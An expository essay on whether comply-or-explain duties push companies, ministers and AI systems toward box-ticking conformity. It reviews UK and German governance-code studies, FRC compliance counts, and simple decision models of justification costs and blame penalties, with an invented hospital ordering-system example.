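# Whether a duty to explain departures from advice pushes people and AI systems into box-ticking conformity

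## What does a comply-or-explain duty ask, and what counts as box-ticking?

A comply-or-explain duty lets an agent, such as a company board, a minister or an AI system, depart from advice or from a provision in a code, provided it states its reasons. The duty is less strict than a binding rule, which allows no exceptions for unusual cases, but stricter than plain advice, which the agent can ignore without explanation. Its best-known use is in corporate governance, the study of how boards and shareholders direct and control companies. Reviewers and regulators there have complained for almost thirty years about box-ticking, which means meeting the form of a duty without exercising the judgement it is meant to prompt.

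The complaint matters beyond company boards. An agent that has to give reasons only when it departs from advice can avoid explaining itself by always following the advice, even when it has good grounds to think the advice is wrong. It can also depart and give an empty explanation. Measuring how often either happens requires first agreeing on what counts as a case.

### Where the duty comes from

The duty goes back to a British report published in December 1992 (Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance, 1992). Most people call the committee the Cadbury Committee, after its chairman, Sir Adrian Cadbury. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession had set it up the year before because they were worried about low confidence in company accounts and in auditors.

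The Cadbury Committee's report contained a Code of Best Practice for listed companies. Under the Code, for instance, most non-executive directors (board members who do not run the business day to day) should be independent of the company, and an executive's contract should not run beyond three years unless shareholders agree. The Committee recommended that each company state in its annual report whether it complied with the Code and give reasons for any departures. The Stock Exchange intended to make this statement a condition of listing, but companies could still depart from the Code's provisions if they explained why.

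The Committee made this choice because companies differ. It wanted each company to follow the Code in light of its own circumstances and to put substance before form. It thought a statute would work less well because it would set a minimum standard and tempt boards to meet the letter of the law and forget its spirit. Ira Millstein, a lawyer who later worked with Cadbury on international governance principles, wrote in the FRC's anniversary essay collection *Comply or Explain* (2012) that Cadbury firmly believed no one prescription was right for all times and places.

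Still, the Committee preferred compliance to explanation, so some of the pressure to conform that later regulators deplored was there from the start. The Committee hoped that shareholder pressure would speed up adoption of the Code, and it asked large institutional investors to use their influence to make companies comply. Smaller companies could, for the time being, give reasons instead of complying, but the Committee told them that full compliance should remain their objective.

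Philip Shrives and Niamh Brennan, two accounting scholars writing in Board Agenda, credit the later name "comply or explain" to William Kay, a journalist at the *Financial Times*. They also trace how the demands on the explanation grew. In 1992 a company had to give "reasons" for not complying. A 1995 report on directors' pay called for it to "explain and justify", and by 2012 the FRC wanted explanations to be "convincing". German codes, by contrast, called only for companies to disclose that they had not complied.

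Companies often depart from the UK Code on mundane matters, such as its current recommendation that a chair serve no more than nine years. Marks & Spencer and British American Tobacco both kept their chairs longer, and the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, cited them as examples of the flexibility the Code allows, according to Board Agenda's *UK watchdog highlights governance code flexibility* (2026).

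### One adviser, one decision-maker

The same structure can apply when one official takes advice from one body. Under section 9 of the *Climate Change Act 2008*, a UK minister who sets a carbon budget, a legal cap on the country's emissions over five years, must first take into account the advice of the Committee on Climate Change. The minister may set a different level from the one the Committee recommends, but must then publish the reasons.

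A softer version covers scientific advice in general. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* tell departments to publicly explain the reasons for policy decisions, "particularly" when a decision is not consistent with the advice. A minister inclined to reject a scientific committee's advice should also normally meet its chair before deciding. The *Good practice guidelines for science advisory committees*, which the government updated in July 2026, repeat the duty to explain.

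An AI system can have the same duty as the minister. In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI system to order medicines. Before each large order, the system consults a human pharmacist, who recommends one of two suppliers. The system may choose the other supplier, but it must then record why in a log that a manager reads. As in the minister's case, there is an adviser, a recommended option, freedom to depart from it, and a record required only when the system does so.

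This case differs from the corporate one in two ways. First, the drafters of a code provision wrote it without knowing the particular company that would read it, whereas the pharmacist is talking about this order and may well know things about it that the system does not. Following her advice will therefore make sense more often than following a code to the letter. Second, an AI system's stated reason may not be what produced its decision. Boards and ministers can also write a presentable reason after the fact, but a manager reading an AI system's log has even less evidence for judging whether that has happened.

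### Following is free and departing is not

All of these arrangements require reasons only from an agent that departs from advice. In its 1992 report, the Cadbury Committee said it did not expect boards to comment separately on each item they complied with, but they had to address each area of non-compliance individually. Marco Becht, a governance scholar in Brussels, wrote in the FRC's anniversary essays that a company that fully complies can say so in one sentence, while the governance statement of a large company with unusual arrangements can run to over a hundred pages. He added that having to explain causes embarrassment.

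The justification cost of a departure is the total burden of having to explain it, including the effort, delay and scrutiny as well as the pages written. Scrutiny can be the largest part. When Marks & Spencer combined the jobs of chairman and chief executive in 2008, against the Code, the head of one of its large shareholders said the company should be complying, not explaining why it wasn't. The law scholar Bobby Reddy, in *Thinking Outside the Box*, cites the remark as a well-known example of investors treating "comply or explain" as "comply or breach".

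The duty applies when an agent disagrees with its adviser, whether or not the adviser is right. An agent that correctly rejects terrible advice has to explain why, but one that follows it doesn't, so a reader of the record never learns why an agent agreed. In June 2026 the UK government announced a carbon budget for 2038 to 2042 that would cut emissions by 87% from 1990 levels, in line with its advisers' recommendation, as Emily Beament reported in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040*. Because the level matched the advice, section 9 required no statement of reasons for choosing it. The lack of a statement leaves it unclear whether the minister worked through the analysis and agreed with it or took the number as given.

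Still, there is a decent case for requiring reasons only for departures. If the advice is usually good, reasons for following it will mostly be dull, and having to write them all down could bury the interesting ones. There is some experience of this under the UK Code, which also requires companies to report how they apply its broad principles, whether or not they depart from any detailed provision. For a few years after 2003, that meant accounting for more than sixty separate elements. According to Reddy, respondents to a 2007 FRC consultation complained that the burden was adding to boilerplate, stock wording so general that it tells readers nothing about the particular case. The FRC cut the requirement back in 2008.

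### Three failures under one name

The phrase "box ticking" entered this debate through the Committee on Corporate Governance's *Final Report* (1998), a review of the Cadbury Code led by Sir Ronald Hampel. Companies had told the committee that shareholders and their advisers checked only whether a company had followed each rule to the letter, and ticked a box if it had. The committee thought this ignored real differences between companies and gave lazy or unscrupulous directors an easy way out. It warned that the next disaster might even come from a company with a perfect compliance record on paper.

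People have since used the phrase for several things that go wrong in different ways and need different remedies.

An agent may follow advice because doing so is less trouble, even when it has good reason to think an alternative is better. This harms the decision itself. The FRC (2026) acknowledged that companies and investors had come to view departures with suspicion, so companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better.

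An agent may also depart from the advice and claim that it complied. When the FRC reviewed annual reports, it found several companies that had reported full compliance but had clearly departed from at least one provision (*Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting*, 2026). The departure may have been sensible, but the report was inaccurate. This is a breach of the duty more than a case of box-ticking, because the company did not meet even the formal requirement to comply or explain.

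An agent can also depart from advice, admit it, and give boilerplate reasons. The FRC's guidance quotes examples from companies whose chairs were not independent. One company reported that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively", which could be said of nearly any chair. The FRC would prefer the company to explain why this chair's skills matter to it, why a new independent chair might not match them, what risks the arrangement carries and when it will end. A departure is well reasoned if it is based on reasons like these, which are specific to the case and can be checked, and careless if it is made without them, whatever its outcome. Readers cannot tell from boilerplate which kind of departure has occurred, because a board with excellent reasons can also be bad at writing them down.

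Reddy counts complying with the letter of a provision but not its spirit as one of the two main forms of box-ticking. This form is harder to classify. Suppose a board appoints an "independent" director who passes every formal test but has never disagreed with the chair. The board's claim to comply is true, so there is no departure for anyone to examine. This is a serious problem for codes, but a smaller one for advice like the pharmacist's, because following her advice involves little more than choosing the supplier she recommends.

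Sensible deference is different from box-ticking. Deference means following advice because it is the advice, whatever one's own assessment, and it is often the right thing to do. Suppose, for illustration, that the pharmacist picks the better of two suppliers nine times in ten, the ordering system does so seven times in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 34% of cases. She will be right in 27% of all cases and the system in 7%, so she will be right in about four out of five disagreements. If the system has no other information, it should follow her advice whenever they disagree.

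Her general record no longer settles the matter when the system has information she lacks. For example, it may have just received notice that her preferred supplier is recalling a batch. So following worse advice is a failure only when the agent has given the adviser's disagreement its proper weight and still has good reason to think the advice is worse.

### Two rates instead of one

Compliance rates are easy to collect but show very little about box-ticking. In November 2026 the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported that 39 of the 100 companies sampled had departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before. Boards may have become bolder or sloppier, or the newly revised Code may have suited fewer of them. The FRC itself said that the number of departures is not what matters.

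Two agents can have the same compliance rate but make very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose an adviser gives advice on 1,000 decisions, each with two options, and is wrong on 200. One agent departs from the advice in exactly those 200 cases, while another departs in 200 cases where the advice is right. Both have a compliance rate of 80%, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 400, because it also follows all the wrong advice.

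To tell such agents apart, we need to know how often each departs from advice that is wrong and how often it departs from advice that is right. A good duty keeps the first rate high and lowers the second. The table gives another invented example, again with 200 wrong pieces of advice in 1,000.

| | Departs when advice is wrong | Departs when advice is right | Compliance rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
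|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 70% | 20% | 70% | 220 |
| Duty that makes the agent more careful | 68% | 8% | 80% | 128 |
| Duty that mostly buys conformity | 40% | 8% | 86% | 184 |

Both duties cut needless departures by 12 percentage points, but the careful agent becomes 2 points worse at catching wrong advice, while the conforming agent becomes 30 points worse. Judged on compliance alone, the duty that produces conformity would look like the best of the three.

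However, the last column shows that even the conforming agent makes fewer mistakes with the duty than without it, 184 against 220. This adviser is right four times in five, so an agent that mostly follows the advice will do fairly well. (An agent that never departed from it would make 200 mistakes, also fewer than 220.) If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the conformity starts to do net harm once the adviser is wrong more than about 29% of the time. With an adviser who is wrong half the time, mistakes would rise from 250 to 340. If following wrong advice is the worse mistake, as it would be with a contaminated medicine, the harm starts at a lower error rate. Showing that the duty made decisions worse, and not only that it produced conformity, therefore requires evidence about the adviser as well as the agent.

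The test is hard to run. Someone has to know which advice was wrong, and a bad outcome does not establish that, since good advice sometimes turns out badly. An experimenter can plant wrong advice and record what the agent does, but nobody has a definitive answer on whether a particular company should keep its chair for a tenth year. The test also needs a comparison without the duty, because an agent that rarely catches wrong advice may just be poorly informed. It has to measure what the agent did, since the agent's own reports may falsely claim compliance.

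Even then, the two rates don't detect boilerplate explanations. An agent could depart from 68% of wrong advice and 8% of right advice and still write the same empty sentence every time. To detect that, someone has to read each explanation and check whether it would fit a different case just as well.

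## Did corporate governance codes produce herding and boilerplate?

Companies have come to follow governance codes more closely, and many of the explanations they publish for departing from them are boilerplate. It is much less clear that the duty to explain caused the conformity, or that the conformity hurt shareholders. It is also harder to show that companies herded, in the strict sense of making a choice because others had made it, than to show that they made the same choice.

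### Fewer departures, poorly explained

For *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, three economists at the London School of Economics, read companies' explanations to find out whether they were empty. They followed 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London, from the end of 1998 to the middle of 2004. They checked each annual report against eight provisions of the Combined Code, which had succeeded the Cadbury Code. The provisions covered matters such as separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive, the number of independent directors, and notice periods for executives. Some reports were missing, which left 1,286 reports and 10,288 chances to comply.

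Companies took 84.7% of those chances. Average compliance with a provision rose from 76.7% at the start to 91.4% at the end, and the share of companies departing from at least one of the eight provisions fell from more than 90% to 44%. The biggest rises were for provisions that went beyond the Cadbury Code. Compliance with the one-year limit on executives' contracts rose from 35% to 80% (the Cadbury Code had allowed three years). Compliance with the provision for a senior non-executive director, someone other than the chairman who can hear concerns, rose from 57% to 92%.

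The explanations were much less impressive. Companies gave none for about 17% of departures, which breached the duty to explain. Arcot and colleagues sorted the rest by whether the company had named specific circumstances that a reader could verify. The engineering group BBA passed by explaining that it had not yet chosen a senior non-executive because three new directors had just joined and the board needed time to settle. Reuters, which called the same appointment "unnecessary at present", did not pass. More than 40% of departures from the provision on senior non-executives came with a specific explanation, but the figure was around 20% for most other provisions and 14% for nomination committees. Even these figures are generous, because the researchers checked only whether a reason was specific and did not judge whether the departure was good for the company.

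From 2001 the share of specific explanations grew because companies with poor explanations moved to full compliance sooner than those with better ones, not because companies were learning to explain themselves. A typical company repeated the same explanation every year until it complied fully. Very few companies moved away from compliance, and only one in the sample did so and gave a specific reason that was more than a passing circumstance.

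Arcot and colleagues concluded that any pressure companies felt was mainly to comply, not to explain their departures well. Companies with weaker explanations complied sooner, which I think also allows a more favourable reading. If the duty is working, boards that can't give specific reasons for their arrangements should be the first to abandon them. It is worrying, though, that boards with better explanations also abandoned theirs, only more slowly.

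The trend continued after 2004. *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) compared FTSE 350 companies in 2004/05 and 2011/12. The number of companies that departed from the code fell from 204 to 125, and the number of departures more than halved, from 537 to 253. Companies gave about 82 explanations for every 100 departures in both periods. Shrives and Brennan think that better explanations matter more than compliance and that companies may be going in the wrong direction.

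### Copying and convergence

A company unsure what to do might comply because it feels pressured, copy another company's departure, or depart for its own reasons and copy someone else's explanation. Shrives and Brennan treat all three as possible results of pressure to conform. The three are easy to confuse, and most of the evidence shows only that companies made similar choices or gave similar explanations.

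Hooghiemstra and van Ees (2011), in *Uniformity as response to soft law*, studied 126 listed companies and found that they largely complied with the Dutch code, possibly because they feared for their reputations. Companies that departed from the code tended to use similar arguments. They may have copied one another, but similar circumstances can also lead to similar arguments. When a director resigns without warning, for example, almost any board will say that it is looking for a replacement.

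Matching text is better evidence. Thanasas, Kontogeorga and Drogalas (2018), in *Does the “capstone” of the “comply or explain” system work in practice?*, examined 1,211 departures by 162 companies on the Athens Stock Exchange, about four-fifths of those listed. They found that companies, mainly small ones, imitated each other, even copying phrases word for word. Shareholders learn nothing about a company from a copied explanation. But the copying doesn't prove that the decision itself was thoughtless, since a board could have debated it at length and then left the drafting to someone who copied another company's report.

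Companies also reuse their own earlier statements. *Flexible or Not?* (Sanderson, Seidl and colleagues, 2010) drew on 48 interviews in Britain and Germany, mostly with company secretaries and in-house lawyers. One British interviewee said they started from last year's statement, checked it for accuracy and were tempted to change very little, partly because hardly anyone sent comments. Even without herding, this practice would produce the repeated explanations that Arcot and colleagues found.

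Some companies do give specific explanations. In *Applying ‘Comply-or-Explain’*, Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts (2009) classified 708 departures by 257 large British and German companies, using reports published in 2006. Almost a quarter of the British departures and almost half of the German ones had no reason or an empty one. The German company CeWe Color justified a departure by saying that it meant to keep its existing practice. But about half of the British explanations referred to the company's own situation, such as a recent listing or the loss of a director. That share is far higher than the one in five that Arcot and colleagues found for most provisions, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Seidl and colleagues looked at a later year and classified the kind of reason a company gave, which is an easier test than whether an outsider could verify it.

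### Investors and proxy advisers

The UK Code leaves shareholders to judge whether an explanation is good enough, and many rely on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. The burden of justifying a departure therefore depends a great deal on how shareholders and their advisers respond. They can undermine the duty to explain by ignoring explanations or by treating every departure as a fault.

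Arcot and colleagues found signs of both. Companies that gave vague explanations didn't improve them, which suggests that shareholders weren't reading closely enough to press for better ones. The chairman of Informa, a publishing company, complained in a 2005 letter to the *Financial Times* that some shareholder organisations ignored explanations and others criticised companies for failing to tick every box.

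The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and explained its departures poorly or not at all. Shareholders apparently let this pass while the company did well. In 2004 it took over a rival, Safeway, and then issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, with three more soon after. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005. By July its shares had fallen nearly 40% behind the FTSE 100 index, and by September it had appointed four more non-executive directors.

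A board watching this might conclude that departing from the code is safe only until something goes wrong. A blame penalty is the extra loss an agent suffers when a departure turns out badly, beyond what it would have suffered for following bad advice. Morrison's experience fits this idea, but it is one case, and its shareholders may have been right that a more independent board would have handled the takeover better.

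Interviewees in the study by Sanderson and colleagues described a more constant pressure to comply. One said comply or explain was "a bit of a myth" for the hundred largest companies. Another was infuriated by auditors who went through the Code with a checklist and wrote "breach" beside anything that did not match it exactly. Others mentioned pressure from the media, or said that defending a trivial departure took more of management's time than complying.

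Some of this pressure may have been imaginary. Sanderson and colleagues found little evidence that investors and other monitors were increasing the pressure to comply in full. One institutional investor told them about a meeting at which directors complained of having to lose an excellent colleague because he had served nine years. The investors replied, one after another, that the board should keep him and explain why, but the directors insisted that he had to go. A board that expects punishment will conform just as readily if it is mistaken, so more tolerant investors will change little until boards notice the tolerance.

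The FRC now accepts much of this account, and says that advisers, as well as companies and investors, are suspicious of departures. In its March 2026 guidance, it asked shareholders and proxy advisers to make room for departures in their voting policies and to count well-explained ones in a company's favour. The FRC is well informed, but it has an interest in defending its flexible code, and it did not estimate how many boards comply against their own judgement.

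Voting policies matter because they can threaten an individual director's re-election. According to Legal 500's *Corporate Governance Key Updates* (2026), the proxy adviser Glass Lewis has told investors in UK companies that it will recommend votes against the chair of an audit or remuneration committee with too few members. An adviser can apply such a policy with discretion, but the chair still has an obvious motive to prefer compliance, even if the board has good reasons for a smaller committee.

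The FRC found false claims of full compliance in annual reports. These claims mislead shareholders and distort the statistics, because a count of disclosed departures misses the concealed ones. The companies most afraid of their shareholders' reaction have the strongest motive to conceal departures.

### The count since 2022

Every year the FRC draws a random sample of 100 companies that follow the Code and counts those reporting at least one departure. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton does a similar exercise for the FTSE 350. The table shows the FRC's counts for 2022 to 2025, from its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), the FRC's latest count, and the percentages from Grant Thornton's *FTSE 350 Boards Embrace Governance as Compliance Levels Climb*.

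| Year of review | Departing companies in the FRC's sample of 100 | Departing companies in Grant Thornton's FTSE 350 review |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 | – |
| 2023 | 63 | – |
| 2024 | 28 | 35% |
| 2025 | 25 | 31% |
| 2026 | 39 | – |

The drop from 63 to 28 mostly reflects one provision rather than a general rush to comply. In its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024), the FRC attributed the fall mainly to the rule that executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of the workforce. Companies had been departing from this rule because of existing contracts, which they gradually replaced. By 2025 only three companies in the sample still had to explain a departure from it.

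Grant Thornton's 2025 review covered 216 large and medium-sized companies. They departed from the code slightly more often than the FRC's sample in both 2024 and 2025. This is surprising because the FRC's sample includes small companies, and Arcot and colleagues and Seidl and colleagues both found that compliance rises with size. But a gap of six or seven points is small when one sample has only 100 companies, and the reviewers may also have treated borderline cases differently. The rate of departures fell in both samples between the two years.

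The FRC's count then jumped to 39. The law firm Macfarlanes reports in its *Corporate Law Update* (2026) that the FRC considers this broadly consistent with a longer-term pattern of about one company in three. That pattern fits Grant Thornton's figures and the last three FRC reviews, but not the counts of 73 in 2022 and 63 in 2023.

Chance differences between the samples could account for much of the rise. If both samples are simple random draws, a 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1 to 27 percentage points, so departures probably did become more common, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. The mix of companies may also have changed, but a larger share of small companies can't explain much of the rise, because the FRC found only slightly more departures among them in 2026, the first year it gave them their own section. Even if small companies departed ten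 points more often than the rest, and their share of the sample went up by twenty points, the overall departure rate would rise by only two points.

The 2026 review was also the first under the revised 2024 Code, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025. Most of the revisions were minor, according to Mondaq's *Corporate Governance Snapshot*. The most common departures in 2026 concerned the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and reviews of the board's performance, all familiar subjects. The FRC's 2025 review had already found small increases in departures on the last two, when companies still reported against the old Code. So the new Code looks like a weak explanation.

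The FRC's own encouragement, in its March guidance, came too late to have caused most of the departures. The guidance appeared on 16 March 2026, when companies with December year-ends were already publishing their reports, and those reports described arrangements from the year before, such as whether a chair had overstayed. It may have persuaded some companies that were still drafting to admit a departure they would otherwise have glossed over. Since the FRC counts the departures that companies report, such admissions would raise the number even if governance practices hadn't changed.

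Attitudes may also have been changing gradually, since the FRC was already welcoming well-explained departures before March, including in its 2025 review. But we can't tell from the published counts whether boards became more willing to depart from the code or more honest about departures they were already making.

The quality of explanations remains uneven. In November 2025 the FRC (2025) said that companies departing from the code were increasingly giving clear reasons specific to their circumstances. A year later it called the quality inconsistent and in need of improvement. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in its *Corporate Reporting* (2026) that almost all departing companies in the 2026 sample at least named the provision concerned. The explanations may not tell readers much more. One quoted in the March guidance says only that the chair's lack of independence "was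 fully explained and justified at the time of appointment", so shareholders have to search old reports for the justification.

### Did conformity cost shareholders anything?

Arcot and colleagues compared the share returns of two portfolios. The first held companies that complied fully or explained their departures specifically, and the second held companies whose explanations were vague or missing. The first earned about 5% a year more. In a companion paper, Arcot and Bruno adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value, and the gap grew to more than 12%. They did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, which could account for some of the gap.

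Companies that complied did not earn significantly more than departing companies as a group, and departing companies that gave specific explanations did about as well as compliers. An investor who marked down every departure was therefore ignoring useful information. Good explanations probably did not cause the higher returns, however. Arcot and colleagues treat a poor explanation as a symptom of poor governance, which seems right because a well-run company is likely to be better at both business and writing annual reports.

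These results don't show that conforming companies would have done better by departing. Any harm from complying would fall on companies that a provision did not suit, and a portfolio of compliers also includes the many companies that it did suit.

A code may not suit companies with a dominant shareholder. Arcot and Bruno (2018), in *Corporate Governance and Ownership*, found that these companies departed from the code more often than others and performed no worse when they had weaker governance by its standards. They argue that a board designed to monitor managers matters less when a large owner is already watching them. Conformity may therefore bring such companies little benefit, but the finding does not show that it harms them.

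Another study, *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime*, links the flexibility of these codes to higher company value and finds that companies do not, on average, use it to avoid improving their governance. This is a good argument for letting companies depart from the codes. The investor's second-hand story about the director who had to leave after nine years is about the most direct evidence that conformity causes actual damage.

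### Perhaps the provisions were good

Compliance may have risen because most of the provisions were sensible. Almost all the British interviewees in the study by Sanderson and colleagues thought the Code reflected best practice, and several noted that it was based on what well-run companies already did. One said that nobody would dream of going without an independent audit committee. On this view, the spread of audit committees is not evidence of herding. But people may come to approve of a rule after complying with it for years, so the interviewees' approval is weaker evidence than it seems.

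Companies have also shown that they can refuse a provision they dislike. The UK Code once barred chairmen from sitting on the committee that sets executives' pay. According to Seidl and colleagues, enough companies persistently declined to comply that the code's drafters changed the rule. The duty to explain clearly didn't stop those boards from departing, but they departed together, so none had to worry much about standing out. A company with a problem that no other company shares faces a harder test because it must depart alone, and its case will never be visible as a mass refusal.

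To tell whether the duty to explain causes herding and boilerplate, we would want to compare companies that must explain their departures from a code with similar companies that need not, but none of these studies does that. In Britain the code and the duty arrived together, so there is no earlier period when companies had the code without the duty.

The closest comparison is between Britain and Germany in the data of Seidl and colleagues. British listing rules required companies to give reasons for departures, while German law at the time required them only to disclose departures, although the German code recommended an explanation. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations from the published figures, adjusted for the different lengths of the codes (48 provisions in Britain and 82 in Germany). In these rows, a description of the company's alternative arrangement counts as a reason.

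| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 129 | 128 |
| Reasons compulsory | Yes | No |
| Companies complying in full | 52% | 14% |
| Average departures per company | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Departures with a reason, per 100 provisions | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Departures with no reason or an empty one, per 100 provisions | 0.6 | 2.7 |

British companies made far fewer departures from the governance code without a proper reason, but they also made fewer justified ones. We would expect the second decline if having to explain puts off some boards that have a decent case for departing.

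The two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show much. The German code was only a few years old, while most of the British provisions had been in place for over a decade. The German companies were smaller on average and more often controlled by a family or another large shareholder, so they had less need to satisfy outside shareholders. More than half of them also departed from a provision requiring them to publish each executive's pay, and a board may have had a reason for doing so that it preferred not to put in writing.

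## When does a cost of explaining lead an agent to follow worse advice?

The comparison between Britain and Germany could not separate the effect of the duty to explain from the effects of other differences between the two countries. A simple decision model lets us isolate that effect because we choose what goes into it. In the model, a cost of explaining leads an agent to follow some advice that it thinks is probably wrong. Whether its decisions get worse as a result depends largely on how well it judges its own chances of being right.

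### The threshold for departing

Suppose an agent and its adviser favour different options, and exactly one of them is right. The right option is worth V to the agent and the wrong one is worth nothing. After giving the adviser's disagreement its proper weight, the agent believes with probability p that its own option is right. Departing from the advice carries a justification cost k whatever the outcome, plus a blame penalty b if the agent's option is wrong.

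An agent that follows the advice expects to get (1 − p)V, because the advice is right whenever the agent's own option is wrong. An agent that departs expects pV − k − (1 − p)b. It should therefore depart when

pV − k − (1 − p)b > (1 − p)V

Collecting the terms in p gives p(2V + b) > V + k + b, so the agent departs only when

p > (V + k + b) / (2V + b)

With V = 10 and no costs, the threshold is 0.5, so the agent picks the option it thinks is more likely to be right. A justification cost of 2 raises the threshold to 12/20, or 0.6. Adding a blame penalty of 5 raises it to 17/25, or 0.68. When p is between 0.5 and the threshold, the agent follows advice that it thinks is more likely wrong than right.

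When the hospital's ordering system disagrees with the pharmacist and has no other information, p is only about 0.2, so it would follow her advice even without a duty to explain. Now suppose news of a possible recall raises p to 0.65. With k = 2 alone, the system would switch suppliers and explain why, but adding the blame penalty would make it order from the supplier she recommended.

An agent that is certain it is right expects no blame penalty, so the penalty alone can't stop it from departing. But once the justification cost k is as large as V, no amount of confidence makes a departure worthwhile. A fixed k also matters most for small decisions. If V were 40 instead of 10, a justification cost of 2 would raise the threshold only to 0.525. This fits the complaint about trivial departures that Sanderson and colleagues heard from companies.

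V is what a right decision is worth to the agent, which may be much less than it is worth to everyone else. Suppose the right supplier is worth 10 to the hospital but only 2.5 to the official who chooses it, because she sees little of the benefit. She still has to write the whole explanation, so with k = 2 she needs to be 90% sure before she departs from the advice. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, describes government agencies in a similar position, because they bear the cost of defending a regulation but are unlikely to take full account of its benefits to the public.

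### The same cost can help or harm

The table covers 100 hypothetical disagreements between an agent and its adviser. The agent's p is 0.55 in 40 of them, 0.65 in 30, and 0.80 in the other 30. The table shows the expected number of right decisions for an agent whose p is accurate, and for an overconfident agent whose true chance of being right is always 0.15 lower than its p.

| Costs | Threshold | Departures | Right decisions, accurate agent | Right decisions, overconfident agent |
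|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 100 | 65.5 | 50.5 |
| k = 2 | 0.60 | 60 | 61.5 | 58.5 |
| k = 2, b = 5 | 0.68 | 30 | 52.5 | 58.5 |

A justification cost of 2 stops both agents from departing from the advice in the 40 cases where p is 0.55. The accurate agent then gets 18 of those cases right instead of 22. The overconfident agent gets 24 right instead of 16, because its true chance of being right by departing was only 0.40.

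The blame penalty also stops departures in the 30 cases where p is 0.65. The accurate agent loses another nine right decisions as a result. The overconfident agent is unaffected because it has an even chance of being right in those cases whether it departs from the advice or follows it.

So the same cost helps the overconfident agent and harms the accurate one. If an agent overestimates its chances by d, a justification cost of 2dV (3 in this example) cancels the error exactly, because it raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5 + d. For an accurate agent, the best cost is zero. Whoever sets the duty therefore needs to know how overconfident the agent is, and few regulators or managers have measured that.

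Counting right decisions also leaves out the cost of the explanations. With k = 2, the overconfident agent gets eight more decisions right, a gain of 80, but it writes 60 explanations at a total cost of 120. If that cost is all staff time, the duty does more good than harm only if someone finds the explanations useful. If much of it is the agent's embarrassment, other people lose less.

A modest justification cost does limited damage when the agent has sound judgement and cares as much as it should about being right, because it then gives up only departures with an expected benefit of k or less. The damage can be much greater when the agent has a small stake in the result, like the official above, or fears blame.

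### Advice that changes what the decision-maker wants

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse a penalty similar to the blame penalty. In their model, an algorithm advises a person, such as a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant or release him on bail. The algorithm uses a large database of past defendants, while the judge has heard this one answer questions in court, so each has information the other lacks. Advice that only added to the judge's information could never make her decisions worse on average. But this advice also changes what she wants, because she suffers an extra loss if she overrules the algorithm and turns out to be wrong.

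One practical reason to expect such a loss is that a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the tests favoured the candidate. The loss may also be lopsided. If a judge releases a defendant against advice and he commits a crime, people will find out, but if she jails a harmless one, nobody sees how he would have behaved outside. McLaughlin and Spiess also give a psychological reason. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so a judge who treats the recommendation as her starting point will feel worse about a mistake she made by departing from it than about one she made by following it.

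In the paper's main example, the judge and the algorithm each receive a random number between 0 and 1, and releasing the defendant turns out badly if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail if its number is above one half, and the judge sees only her own number and the recommendation. The error rates below assume that wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing someone are equally bad, and that the judge faces a penalty only for releasing someone against advice.

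| What the judge faces | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 25% |
| A recommendation and no penalty | 12.5% |
| A penalty twice as bad as an ordinary mistake | 14.1% |
| A penalty so large that she never overrules advice to jail | 18.75% |

With the penalty in the third row, the judge releases a defendant against advice only if she is at least 75% sure. The threshold formula also gives 75% when k = 0 and b = 2V.

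Even a very frightened judge does better here with advice than without it, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible way of giving recommendations leads to worse decisions than giving none. The danger is greatest when mistakes are likely whatever the judge does, because the judge may then decide largely out of a wish to agree with the algorithm.

They also prove that a larger penalty never improves the decisions of a judge who estimates every probability correctly. This is consistent with the example of the overconfident agent, because such a judge has no overconfidence for the penalty to offset. Whether real judges are more like her or the overconfident agent is an empirical question. Albright's study of actual bail decisions, which they cite, found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

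Their remedy is to change the advice. If judges are too reluctant to overrule a recommendation to jail a defendant, the algorithm should make that recommendation less often. It can also answer "don't know" when it is unsure, which leaves the judge free to use what she has learned in court. If the judge faces no penalty for either decision after a "don't know", she and a well-designed algorithm together can do at least as well as either would alone.

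### Reputation and copying

A blame penalty can arise even if nobody sets out to punish departures, as long as people are trying to work out who is competent. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore important information of their own. This can be rational for the managers even though it is wasteful for society.

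In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Smart managers receive useful signals about whether the investment will succeed, and dumb ones receive noise, but no manager knows which kind he is. The labour market judges them by what they chose and what happened. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. Two managers who disagree therefore both look more likely to be dumb, so the second one copies the first.

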